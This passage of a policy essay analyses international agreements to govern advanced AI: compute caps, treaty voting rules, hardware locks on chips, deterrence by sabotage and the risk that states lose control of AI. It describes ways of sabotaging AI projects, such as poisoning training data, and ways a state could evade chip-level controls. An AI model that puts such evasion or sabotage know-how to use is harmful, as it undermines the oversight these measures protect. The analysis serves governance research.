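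Breakout takes longer if the violator has to build a data centre first. Scher and colleagues accept that a violator could break out quickly under their agreement because it leaves existing chips in use. If members dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to replace what was lost. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier course to preserve the benefits of existing AI. Their agreement would gather large groups of chips in declared facilities, which are easier to monitor and shut down.

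Simple rules also help inspectors. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a regime is more likely to fail to detect violations in time if it tries to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing power than if it forbids everything above a certain speed. This creates a dilemma for a regime that has to adapt, because a single numerical limit is easy to check but goes out of date. Tests of what each model can do would follow the danger more closely, but they would also give members more to argue about.

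On the fourth question, states will want to keep access to computing capacity in case the regime fails. On the fifth, MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues proposes that the United States and China proceed in stages. They would start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking chips at home. They would then tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits. In late 2026 they were still near the beginning of these stages.

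### Whether caps keep rivals too close

Emery-Xu and colleagues also question whether applying the same cap to everyone makes the world safer. If AI development has large economies of scale, a leader that keeps pulling ahead may become impossible to catch. Its rivals would then have less to gain by cutting corners on safety, so accidents would become less likely. A cap would hold the leader back while the others caught up. At worst, it could leave as many competitors as possible just short of a dangerous advance, each tempted to cheat. If each had a 3% chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one cheated would be 6% with two competitors and 22% with eight.

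Cheaper chips strengthen this objection because they let more states train right up to the cap. But the objection assumes that followers eventually give up, and so far Chinese developers haven't. A widening lead can also break an agreement, as in the bargaining models. A cap therefore reduces the danger of a large shift in power but increases the danger from cheating, so it is worthwhile only if members can detect cheating in time.

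### MIRI's thresholds and who may change them

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets these limits on a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, members must forbid it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.

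A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers had already trained some models with more compute than the main cap allows. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the cap low partly to leave room for better algorithms.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week.

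Members could not keep lowering these numbers indefinitely to keep up with better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer computers, so the limit would reach ordinary home machines in roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those machines, and think it would be wrong to try. They would therefore also restrict research that makes training much more efficient, so that the thresholds would not have to fall as fast. This is probably the most controversial part of the draft, but without something like it, an adjustable threshold would work for only a few years.

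A Coalition Technical Body would test models from the monitored band to measure what capabilities a given amount of compute can now produce. It could then propose new thresholds, which either member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto. In an emergency, the body's Director-General could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Amendments to the articles would need consensus on the council. All parties would meet for a review every three years. Over that time, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of 27 if it fell 3x a year, or 216 if it fell 6x a year.

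To see how well a procedure works after a shift in power, suppose A, B and C are the leading members of an agreement. Since signing, A has built far more data centres than the other two. Better algorithms have made the cap too loose, and technical staff propose cutting it by two-thirds. A objects because the cut would restrict it the most.

If A sits on MIRI's council, it can veto the cut and keep the old cap in force. The Director-General could still impose the lower cap for 30 days, although the draft leaves it unclear whether A could veto that too. Without a seat, A can't block the cut and could lawfully escape it only by withdrawing on 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

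Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, and it does make the cap harder to raise. But the cap also loosens in effect as algorithms improve, without any vote, and the consensus rule then lets any member who is happy with that block a tighter cap.

### Binding adjustments in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives no single country such a veto. Its members can adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces this rule. Adding a new chemical requires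 an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Members have repeatedly used adjustments to tighten limits. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments they adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound all members from September 1993. They brought forward the end of most chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) production in richer countries from 2000 to 1996. An adjustment can also change a single number. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that members lowered a percentage from 3.1 to 2.8 in the formula that caps one group of CFC substitutes.

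The original voting rule also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. A 1990 amendment, whose text UNEP (the UN's environment programme) publishes, replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

If an AI agreement copied the original rule but counted compute instead of chemicals, any member with more than half the compute could block every adjustment. The United States may well have that much. A would also gain a veto just as it outgrew the others, when its interests had moved furthest from theirs. Under the present rule, A would lose the vote, and the lower cap would bind it.

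Even then, the cap would take effect late. Members of the protocol must receive a proposal six months before the meeting that decides on it, and the decision normally takes another six months to come into force. Over that year the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of 3 to 6, so a cut of two-thirds would at best offset that year's progress. Members would have to set the cap for the technology they expected to exist when it came into force.

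A great power also probably wouldn't accept being outvoted on AI. Members of the Montreal Protocol had less reason to resist limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, because industry found substitutes for most of them and richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones with the cost. The protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it, which makes leaving unattractive. Members have in practice agreed on adjustments by consensus, so their record doesn't show how a powerful state would respond to losing a vote on something vital to its security.

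### Rules inside the chips

A member of an ordinary treaty can ignore a vote it loses. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would make this harder by building enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a secure processor that checks what the chip does. The processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed certain rules, or block forbidden jobs.

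The technology is still a proposal. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected that it would take another two to five years to develop chip security good enough for international monitoring, plus time to install it. Rival governments would also have to trust the design. They could develop it together and justify every design choice to one another. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would work only when the processors agree.

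If chips enforce the rules, members need a way to change the rules in the chips' software. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexHEG, suggest starting with a small group of approvers, made up of major states or blocs. Every approver must sign a new ruleset before the chips accept it. This protects each approver from rules that the others might design to harm it, but it also lets the approver least worried about a danger decide how strict the rules can be, because it can block stricter ones by not signing.

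Each ruleset would also expire, perhaps after three months. Chips that had not received a new one by then would stop working, so nobody could keep using old rules by never installing the update. But a failed negotiation could then shut down every chip in the system, so Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the old ruleset without the rest. In our case, the outcome depends largely on how many signatures an extension requires. If one is enough, A can keep the old rules in force alone. If it takes two out of three, A needs help from B or C, and those two can together threaten to let the ruleset expire. With only the United States and China as approvers, either each can preserve the old rules alone or each can shut down every chip.

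The main alternative is a supermajority vote. If members have ten votes in total and a new ruleset needs seven, A can block it with four votes but not with three. If A is outvoted, its chips enforce the lower cap anyway. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to foresee this and insist on enough votes to block changes, which would restore the veto. States might accept fewer votes if they were uncertain who would end up in the minority, but that uncertainty is gone once A has pulled ahead.

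A baseline ruleset would soften the effect of expiry. Chips would fall back to a stricter set of permanent rules instead of stopping, and could still do small computations and perhaps run models already known to be safe. Hospitals and businesses could carry on while large training runs stopped. If A blocked the cut and nobody extended the old rules, A could no longer do any large training runs. Aarne and Petrie warn that a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, and that major states would probably not accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

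Members could also agree to limit future rules, for example by banning rulesets that single out one country. This might reassure A when it signs, but it would not settle the dispute, because the lower cap applies to everyone equally and still hurts A the most. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that anyone could define unfair treatment precisely enough for a chip to check.

A ratchet is a simpler rule of this kind that only allows limits to be loosened. Members would start by forbidding nearly all large computations, then add exceptions as they learned which were safe. Because the rule never tightens the limits, A could not keep them loose by blocking a change. It would need the approvers' consent for more freedom, so a deadlock would leave the strict rules in place. However, better algorithms could make even computations below the original threshold dangerous, and members would have no way to lower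 the threshold. They also could not force anyone to install a fix for a security flaw.

### What deadlock leaves in force

The outcome of these disputes depends on what each side loses if nobody gives way. The losses in this table are invented, but they show why B and C may be unable to use their power to let a ruleset expire.

| Outcome | Loss to A | Loss to B and to C, each |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts the lower cap | 6 | 0 |
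| The old cap continues | 0 | 5 |
| All chips stop working | 20 | 10 |
| Chips fall back to the baseline | 8 | 2 |

If the old cap continues by default, A refuses the cut and loses nothing. If the default is instead that all chips stop, B and C can threaten to withhold their signatures. But each would lose 10 by carrying out the threat and only 5 by giving in. A knows this, so it still refuses, and the parties extend the old ruleset.

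With a baseline, B and C would rather let the old ruleset expire, because they then lose 2 instead of 5. A would lose 8 under the baseline but only 6 under the lower cap, so it signs. The milder penalty works better because B and C are willing to impose it.

Members could get a similar effect without special hardware by writing a schedule of cuts into the agreement. The cap might fall by two-thirds each year unless every member agreed to stop the cut, so A would need the others' consent to keep the cap from falling. But if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the schedule would become stricter than the danger required, and B or C could demand concessions before agreeing to relax it.

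None of these defaults can keep A in the agreement if it would lose less by leaving than by staying. If A would lose 7 by leaving and 6 by staying, it accepts the lower cap. With flexHEG, A's loss from leaving could be high at first, because its chips would still need the other approvers' signatures. Once A can make enough chips outside the system, it might lose only 4 by leaving. B and C would then have to offer A at least 2 to accept the lower cap. They would still be better off, since each gains 5 from it.

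## Arrangements that leave no party helpless if the agreement fails

A strong member may stay in an agreement because it would lose a lot by leaving, but this isn't guaranteed, so the others also have to consider what would happen to them if it left. States are more willing to accept an agreement if its sudden collapse would not leave them decisively behind, which is one reason Emery-Xu and colleagues expect major powers to prefer NPT+.

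Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, a state gains 10 if an agreement lasts and loses 60 if it collapses, because a collapse would leave the state helpless. If the chance of collapse is 20%, signing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the state refuses. If the state keeps enough AI capacity to limit the loss to 20, signing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it signs, even though the agreement is no more likely to last.

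States could protect themselves by dividing the dangerous technology among themselves, or by each keeping the means to wreck the others' projects. In 1946, American advisers drew up a plan to divide atomic energy.

### Spreading the atomic plants

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Its five authors included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. They first tried to design an inspection system, but agreed unanimously that inspection alone would not provide security.

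Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would often have to guess what a country intended. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people as well as check instruments. Few talented scientists would want this work. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were watching, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Above all, each country would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

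Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and run all the dangerous plants, leaving safer activities to countries and companies. This would simplify inspectors' work, because any enrichment plant outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The plan depended on the fact that nobody could produce atomic energy on a large scale without uranium. They acknowledged that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead.

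The Authority's plants would still have to stand on some country's territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests that the Authority's charter should spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. Its writers did not expect the Authority to defend a plant against the country around it, and thought a UN guard could be little more than a token. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would be safe because they had similar plants on theirs.

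The Authority would also keep stockpiles small and, where it could, dilute the material so that nobody could put it straight into a bomb. A country that seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, and the seizure would warn everyone else.

### Why the plan failed

This balance would have existed only once the plan was complete. In 1946 the United States had the only bombs and the main plants for making them. It would have given up these advantages in stages, and the plan did not require it to stop making bombs at the start. In its chapter on the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down partway.

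The Soviet Union had no such assurance. The Authority's first major task would be to take control of raw materials, so the Soviet government would have had to let outsiders survey its uranium while the United States still had its bombs. The completed plan protected every major power against a collapse, but only the United States had that protection during the transition.

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violations and proposed that no country could veto them, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. Both subjects had been deliberately left out of the original. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and objected that the plan did not ban the bomb. It abstained in the vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan was dead, according to the Department of Energy's *international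 control*.

Fairer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the negotiations, as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American ones. This is one man's recollection, but it fits what both governments did. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that radical schemes of control can attract broad support that is partly cynical.

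Nobody tried dispersal, so the episode is weak evidence about whether it would have worked. It does show how hard it is to move from one country's lead to a balance of power.

### Where an AI project's computers would stand

An international monopoly on AI would apply the 1946 plan to advanced chips instead of uranium. The location of its data centres would largely determine who could seize them and who could shut them down.

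| Location of the data centres | What the host gains by seizing them | What the other members can do |
|---|---|---|
| All in one leading state | The whole project | Attack a great power, or accept the loss |
| Balanced among several members | Its own share | Continue with their own shares |
| At one exposed site in a weak state | The whole project, but no way to defend it | Disable the site |

Balancing data centres among host countries would protect members less reliably than balancing atomic plants would have. A country that seized an enrichment plant would have needed a year or more to build a useful arsenal, but one that seized a data centre could start using the models on it almost at once. The other hosts could respond just as quickly if they had the same models and enough chips. But a host with 60% of the project's chips would have one and a half times as many as all the others together.

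Reaching a balance would also be difficult. In the 2025 dataset on AI supercomputers, the United States had about five times China's capacity, so a project that kept all the American chips in use would have to increase China's capacity about fivefold. The United States currently restricts chip sales to China to prevent a much smaller increase. As in 1946, the leading state would have to give up its advantage before the arrangement could protect the others.

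A balance at signing might not last. If one member had the only factories that could make more chips, it could seize its share of the project and outgrow the others within a few years. A member with more electricity or better engineers could do more with the same number of chips. The project would have to keep moving capacity between members to restore the balance, and the member losing capacity would have to consent to each move.

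Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the opposite: putting the project somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could stop it by threatening a conventional strike. They point out that the supply of new chips is already in a similar position, since the Taiwanese factories are highly vulnerable to the leading powers. But a state may try to occupy a site that others can destroy, which is also a risk in Taiwan. A state that destroys the project to stop a rival also loses its own share of the benefits.

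Wherever the data centres are, a state could capture the project without seizing them. It could place loyal staff in the project, steal the models, or win enough votes to direct the work. Under the 1946 plan, staff would have come from many countries, and a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would have been in charge of oversight. Theft is a bigger problem for AI than it was for uranium, because a spy can copy a model without anything going missing. Keeping the models at more sites increases the risk. If each site had a 2% chance of losing the models to a spy in a given year, the risk for a project with five sites would be almost 10%.

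Members could also share control of the chips themselves, as in the flexHEG proposals, with each government holding a key. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own.

### Less inspection, but more concentrated power

The case for a monopoly is that it needs less intrusive inspection than a cap on training. Under a cap, states and companies keep their large data centres, so inspectors have to find out what is being trained in each centre. Under a monopoly, they mainly have to check that nobody outside the project has enough chips to train advanced AI. Scientists could still write code and analyse data in their own countries. If AI has large economies of scale, the project might also get so far ahead that even a great power would see no point in competing.

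This advantage shrinks if less advanced AI is also dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that some form of global verification would be necessary anyway if modest systems could help terrorists make biological weapons. Better algorithms also reduce the advantage. Chips resemble uranium only while advanced AI needs large numbers of them, and each gain in efficiency makes AI a little more like a technology built from common materials such as clay or iron. The 1946 report predicted that new knowledge would shift the line between safe and dangerous activities, but left open who should have the power to redraw it.

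The main objection is that a monopoly concentrates power. A few states could take over the project and exclude the rest, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries in the Global South to be especially wary of this. The project's leaders could also seize power. Supporters can reply that the project would have no army, just as a scientific agency with atomic material would have had no bombers. That is less reassuring for AI, because a capable enough system might be able to attack through computer networks or design weapons for a government willing to build them. The members would be safer if they could shut the project down without its cooperation.

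### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could also keep one another in check without a common project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

If a state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, its rivals have reason to stop the project. The state knows this, so it has less reason to start.

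A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They think AI powers already face this threat of sabotage from each other, whether or not anyone signs a treaty.

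The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats differ. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while a state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival finishes. In the bargaining models this is preventive action, only less violent than war. MAIM therefore has three requirements:

- States must be able to see rival projects well enough to know which are dangerous.
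- They must be able to reach the data centres, or something those centres depend on.
- They must agree, at least roughly, on which activities would justify an attack.

The threat of sabotage must also be strong enough to deter a bid for dominance. Suppose a state loses 20 by making a bid, whether or not it works, and success is worth 100. The bid is worthwhile unless rivals have at least an 80% chance of stopping it. If success is worth 1,000, they need a 98% chance. The more a state expects to gain from superintelligence, the more reliable sabotage has to be. If success is worth 1,000 but the state would lose another 200 as punishment for a failed bid, a chance of about 82% would be enough, but threatening such punishment makes a wider war more likely.

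### Objections to MAIM

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that a standoff based on threats of sabotage would be stable. They rate its risk of war as high and the risk that humans lose control of AI as medium. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which prefers an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI development.

Their main concern is that training may not always require the many thousands of advanced chips that let rivals see and sabotage AI projects today. Jason Ross Arnold raises a related problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer in their original paper. They think spies can learn a lot from developers' phones and workplace messages, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually do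 the inspecting and report only whether a project had broken the rules, without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative, and each government would still have to trust the inspecting system.

Barnett and Scher also see a conflict in how well AI developers should protect their models. Security would have to keep out terrorists and criminals but still let rival governments watch or interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues want stronger protection against theft by rogue actors, which would also make covert sabotage harder. Better security at the laboratory would not stop a missile strike on a power station, but such a strike is far more dangerous than tampering with a training run.

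Even a limited attack could escalate. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments make clear in advance how they would respond at each stage, develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres away from cities. This would reduce accidental casualties and some misunderstandings. But a state whose data centre had burned down could still attack the other side's in return. A state might also mistake a failed training run for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable enough to hide an attack, which also makes ordinary failures look suspicious.

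Governments would have particular trouble agreeing on a red line. The clearest candidate is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. However, developers already use AI in their research and could hand over the remaining work gradually, so a rival might never find a single step serious enough to justify an attack. If the rival would lose 100 should a project succeed, and expects to lose 30 by attacking, it should attack only when it thinks success is more than 30% likely. The project's owner can try to keep the rival's estimate just below 30% until it is too late to stop the project.

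*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to critics, claims in its title that deterrence is better than the alternatives. The comparison favours MAIM over a voluntary pause without verification, because armed forces want some of the abilities that such a pause would forbid, but it is less persuasive against a verified agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will encourage states to accept verification. Barnett and Scher also want to know how a standoff could turn into an agreement. MAIM may therefore be more useful for discouraging a race during negotiations than as a lasting substitute for them.

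### If one side becomes harder to hit

MAIM depends on mutual vulnerability, so it weakens if one side learns to protect its projects. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would be difficult at present. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and the project's cost could rise to several hundred billion dollars. The site would be hard to cool or enlarge. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and rivals would have years to sabotage it before it opened.

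Besides burying its facilities, a developer could protect its work by splitting it among many sites, or by using better AI to find weaknesses in its own software before its rivals do. Suppose a rival has a 90% chance of disabling any one site. If a project has five sites, and any one of them could finish the work alone, the rival has only a 59% chance of disabling all five. Splitting a training run slows it down, but a state with a comfortable lead might accept the delay.

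The leading state would probably gain these defences first. If it could then stop its rival's projects while its own were safe, the threat of sabotage would protect its lead instead of the balance of power. A rival that expected this would have a reason to attack while it still could. The rival's nuclear weapons would give it some protection, since it could threaten other targets even if it couldn't reach the data centres. But that protection would also disappear if AI made it possible to find its submarines and mobile missiles.

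Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings, modelled on the ABM Treaty, that neither side will fortify its data centres. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose keeping large data centres visible and vulnerable by borrowing another of the treaty's rules, a ban on deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites. But the United States left the treaty once missile defence looked more promising, and an AI version would face the same pressure, perhaps much sooner.

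### Hegemony and who would resist it

Weaker states have some way to resist under a balanced monopoly or a working system of mutual sabotage, but none under hegemony. The United States showed restraint when it alone had atomic bombs, but Emery-Xu and colleagues see no reason to assume that the first state to dominate AI would do the same.

Barnett and Scher examine a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. To succeed, the government would have to stay ahead, keep terrorists from getting its models, avoid a war and keep control of its own AI. It would also have to turn better AI into power over other countries, and prevent anyone in the US from using the project to seize control. If each of these six tasks had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at all of them would be about 26%.

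China would have the most reason to resist, and more means than most countries. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would notice a huge American project by satellite and would not wait for the result. Many of the best researchers for such a project are Chinese nationals, which would give China more chances to spy on it. Russia is much weaker in AI but would fear for its nuclear forces, so it too might threaten to attack.

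America's allies would be more divided. Some might prefer American dominance to a Chinese lead or a dangerous race, but they would lose most of their influence over the United States once it no longer needed their help. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could resist by withholding equipment, chips or memory, though only until the United States could make its own. Poorer countries that already depend on foreign technology would lose less independence, but they could no longer play one great power off against another. Americans would also have reasons to object, because a government with AI that powerful would depend less on its citizens.

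These states and groups would have to act before the leader's position was secure, so the period before hegemony could be more violent than hegemony itself. A lead that grew through commercial success might provoke less resistance than a declared bid for dominance, because no single advance would give rivals an obvious reason to attack. The leading state could also promise to share the benefits, but the commitment problem would make that promise hard to believe.

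## Binding the party that comes out stronger

The commitment problem is hardest when a promise must bind a state that has become strong enough to ignore it. Suppose a state promised years ago not to use a lead in AI against its rivals. It now has AI that they can't match, its data centres are safe from sabotage, and it no longer needs anyone else's chips or markets.

Researchers have proposed binding the stronger party with chips that no state fully controls, with penalties or constraints that the leading state accepts in advance, and with AI agents that refuse to break a treaty. The practical questions for each proposal are whether the stronger party could undo the arrangement, how long that would take, whether the others would see it happening, and whether anything of the kind exists today.

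### Two things a leading state could promise

Aarne and Petrie, whose work on flexHEG covers how chips could enforce shared rules, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any major state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader advance but assures other states that its AI won't threaten their independence, and above all that it won't make their nuclear weapons useless.

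States could try to preserve the balance by capping the compute used in training. But a state with more chips could still run more AI systems on research and find better algorithms sooner. A cap on each state's total data-centre capacity would reduce this advantage, and inspectors could check compliance by tracking chips. The leading state could also share its best model by placing it on other states' flexHEG chips. Those states could use the model in private, and the leading state could not take it back, but they could not copy it or remove its safeguards.

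A sovereignty guarantee could ban technologies that clearly undermine nuclear deterrence, such as advanced missile defence, as the ABM Treaty did. But nobody can list the technologies a far better AI might invent, so a full guarantee would require other states to monitor the leader's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie also consider drones that verifiably refuse to take part in an attack, but count this idea among their most speculative.

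The two guarantees, respect for sovereignty and a balance of power, conflict because they divide the gains from AI differently. The leader would much rather promise to respect sovereignty, since it could then keep most of the benefits of being ahead. A lagging state has reason to insist on a balance of power while it still has military and economic leverage. If it accepts the weaker sovereignty promise, it may be far behind in everything by the time an unforeseen weapon appears, and too weak to demand more. The hardest case is when the balance of power is already lost, because only the sovereignty guarantee is left and it is the harder one to check.

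### Training runs that need several keys

One form of balance-of-power guarantee would still give a lagging state some power over the leader. Each bloc's chips could need a licence that the other blocs must regularly sign to renew, so each bloc could switch off much of the others' computing power. A narrower veto would cover only training runs that go beyond anything done before. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use these vetoes often. As with deterrence by sabotage, the threat would give lagging states leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

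The arrangement resembles the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. Scher and colleagues would have people enforce a similar rule, by requiring written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If cryptographic keys enforced it instead, the chips would not start without every required signature.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates shared control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility grades. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would hold the keys, how to store them, or what should happen if one government doesn't answer.

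*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related design in more engineering detail. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would stop a piece of essential circuitry from working without a valid licence, which could require several parties' consent. According to Ansari, 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. A state trying to free its chips would have to defeat blocks throughout each one, although the blocks would lack the protection of a single sealed enclosure.

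If the keys only control the start of training runs, the leader could keep using models it has already trained. To restrain a state that is already ahead, the keys would have to cover the use of models too. But then a rival could also shut down models that the leader's hospitals and businesses rely on, and few governments would agree to that.

The stronger party could escape in several ways, some much faster than others. It could make chips without the locks, but this would probably take years and be hard to hide, because no country yet has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping that supply chain divided on purpose.

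It could also slip altered chips through the factory. If inspectors examine one in every thousand finished chips, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips, and a 99% chance if there are 5,000. This protects well against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but poorly against theft, since a single altered chip might be enough to copy a model out of the system.

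A state could escape the rules fastest through a flaw in the chips' software, because one flaw might free a very large number of chips at once. If the state that found the flaw also had a veto over updates, it could block changes to the rules while every other state stayed bound by them. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this possibility alone might make some states refuse to join.

None of this is ready. Ansari classes flexHEG among ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He cites estimates that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, a total of five and a half to eight years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few guarantees or none. Funding has been small, with flexHEG projects receiving about $4 million in November 2024, according to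 the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*

The hardware controls closest to becoming law would give the United States power over buyers of American chips without binding the United States itself. The US Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, but it would not let anyone switch them off (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

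### When defection pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether a flexHEG agreement between two major powers would last. Each power can cooperate or secretly defect. Once a defection comes to light, the agreement collapses and both powers race. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race. A value of 2 would make victory worth twice as much as cooperation.
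- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the state that defects first wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. The first defector can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), while its rival can expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × (1 − P(W|D)). Cooperation is stable if defecting is worth less than cooperating:

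U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Cooperation is worth 1 in every case. In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A state then gains by defecting only if its chance of winning is above about 74%, because 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) is 0.74. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions. A state defects where the figure in the table is above 1.

| Defector's chance of winning | Winning worth 1.5, 10% risk of catastrophe | Winning worth 1.5, 20% risk | Winning worth 2, 10% risk |
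|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.62 |

If the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/U(W), or one third when winning is worth 1.5, defection doesn't pay even for a state that is sure to win. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from their condition.)

The paper says that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join an agreement. That is true if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, but with the figures in the paper's main example, the state would rather race. The weaker state could then offer concessions. A race would be worth only 0.27 to the weaker state, so it could give the leader the extra 0.08 the leader needs and still do much better than by racing. The concessions would have to grow as the leader's chances improved.

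Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two types of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, flexHEG chips prove what they have been used for but don't block anything. A state can defect at once, but its rival can respond just as quickly, so the first defector's chance of winning stays close to 50%. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work. Defection is harder, but a state that secretly finds a way around the rules gains a larger lead, because its rival's chips still block that work. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification-only agreements to be more stable in most cases.

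Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a world in which breaking the rules even briefly could bring a decisive advantage. A ruleset would then be safer because it could stop the attempt. But if states could check compliance almost in real time, a defector would have to succeed within hours, which Aarne and Petrie don't find plausible at present.

The preference for verification depends on the two powers being roughly equal. If one has three times as many chips, the other remains far behind even if it responds immediately, so the leader's chance of winning is well above 50%. Once power has shifted, locks on the leader's chips become more valuable because the threat of a response is weaker.

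Aarne and Petrie admit several simplifications. The most important is that the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than human extinction. Most governments would prefer defeat. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, a state with a 70% chance of winning can expect 0.9 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.3), or 1.03, from defecting. It then abandons an agreement that it keeps in the original model.

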